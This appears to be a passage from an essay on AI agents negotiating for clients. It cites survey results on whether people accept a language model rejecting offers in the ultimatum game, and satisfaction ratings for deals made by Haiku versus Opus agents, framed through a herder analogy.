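An agent that protects its client by refusing bad offers also needs other people to tolerate its refusals. In one of two experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. They paid participants extra for giving the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people thought others would say. Participants rated rejection by a language model acting for someone about as appropriate as rejection by a person. A herder could therefore let a calm agent refuse offers for him without breaking an obvious social rule, at least among Americans judging a simple game.

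None of these experiments tested what would happen to people whose agents acted on their extrapolated values. To find out, researchers would have to compare agents that shared a client's temper with agents that followed the calmer wishes the client would have on reflection, and tell opponents which kind they faced. The studies also used models that are no longer the best available, and because the results varied so much between models, they may not hold for newer ones.

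*Project Deal* suggests that clients who kept their disposition to get angry might still not notice when a weaker agent got them a worse deal. Employees rated deals made by Haiku as fair as deals made by Opus, 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A herder who sees an empty pen knows he has been robbed and gets angry. If his agent sells his sheep for a few dollars less than a better agent would have got, he has no reason to be angry with anyone, so his neighbours have no reason to fear his anger.
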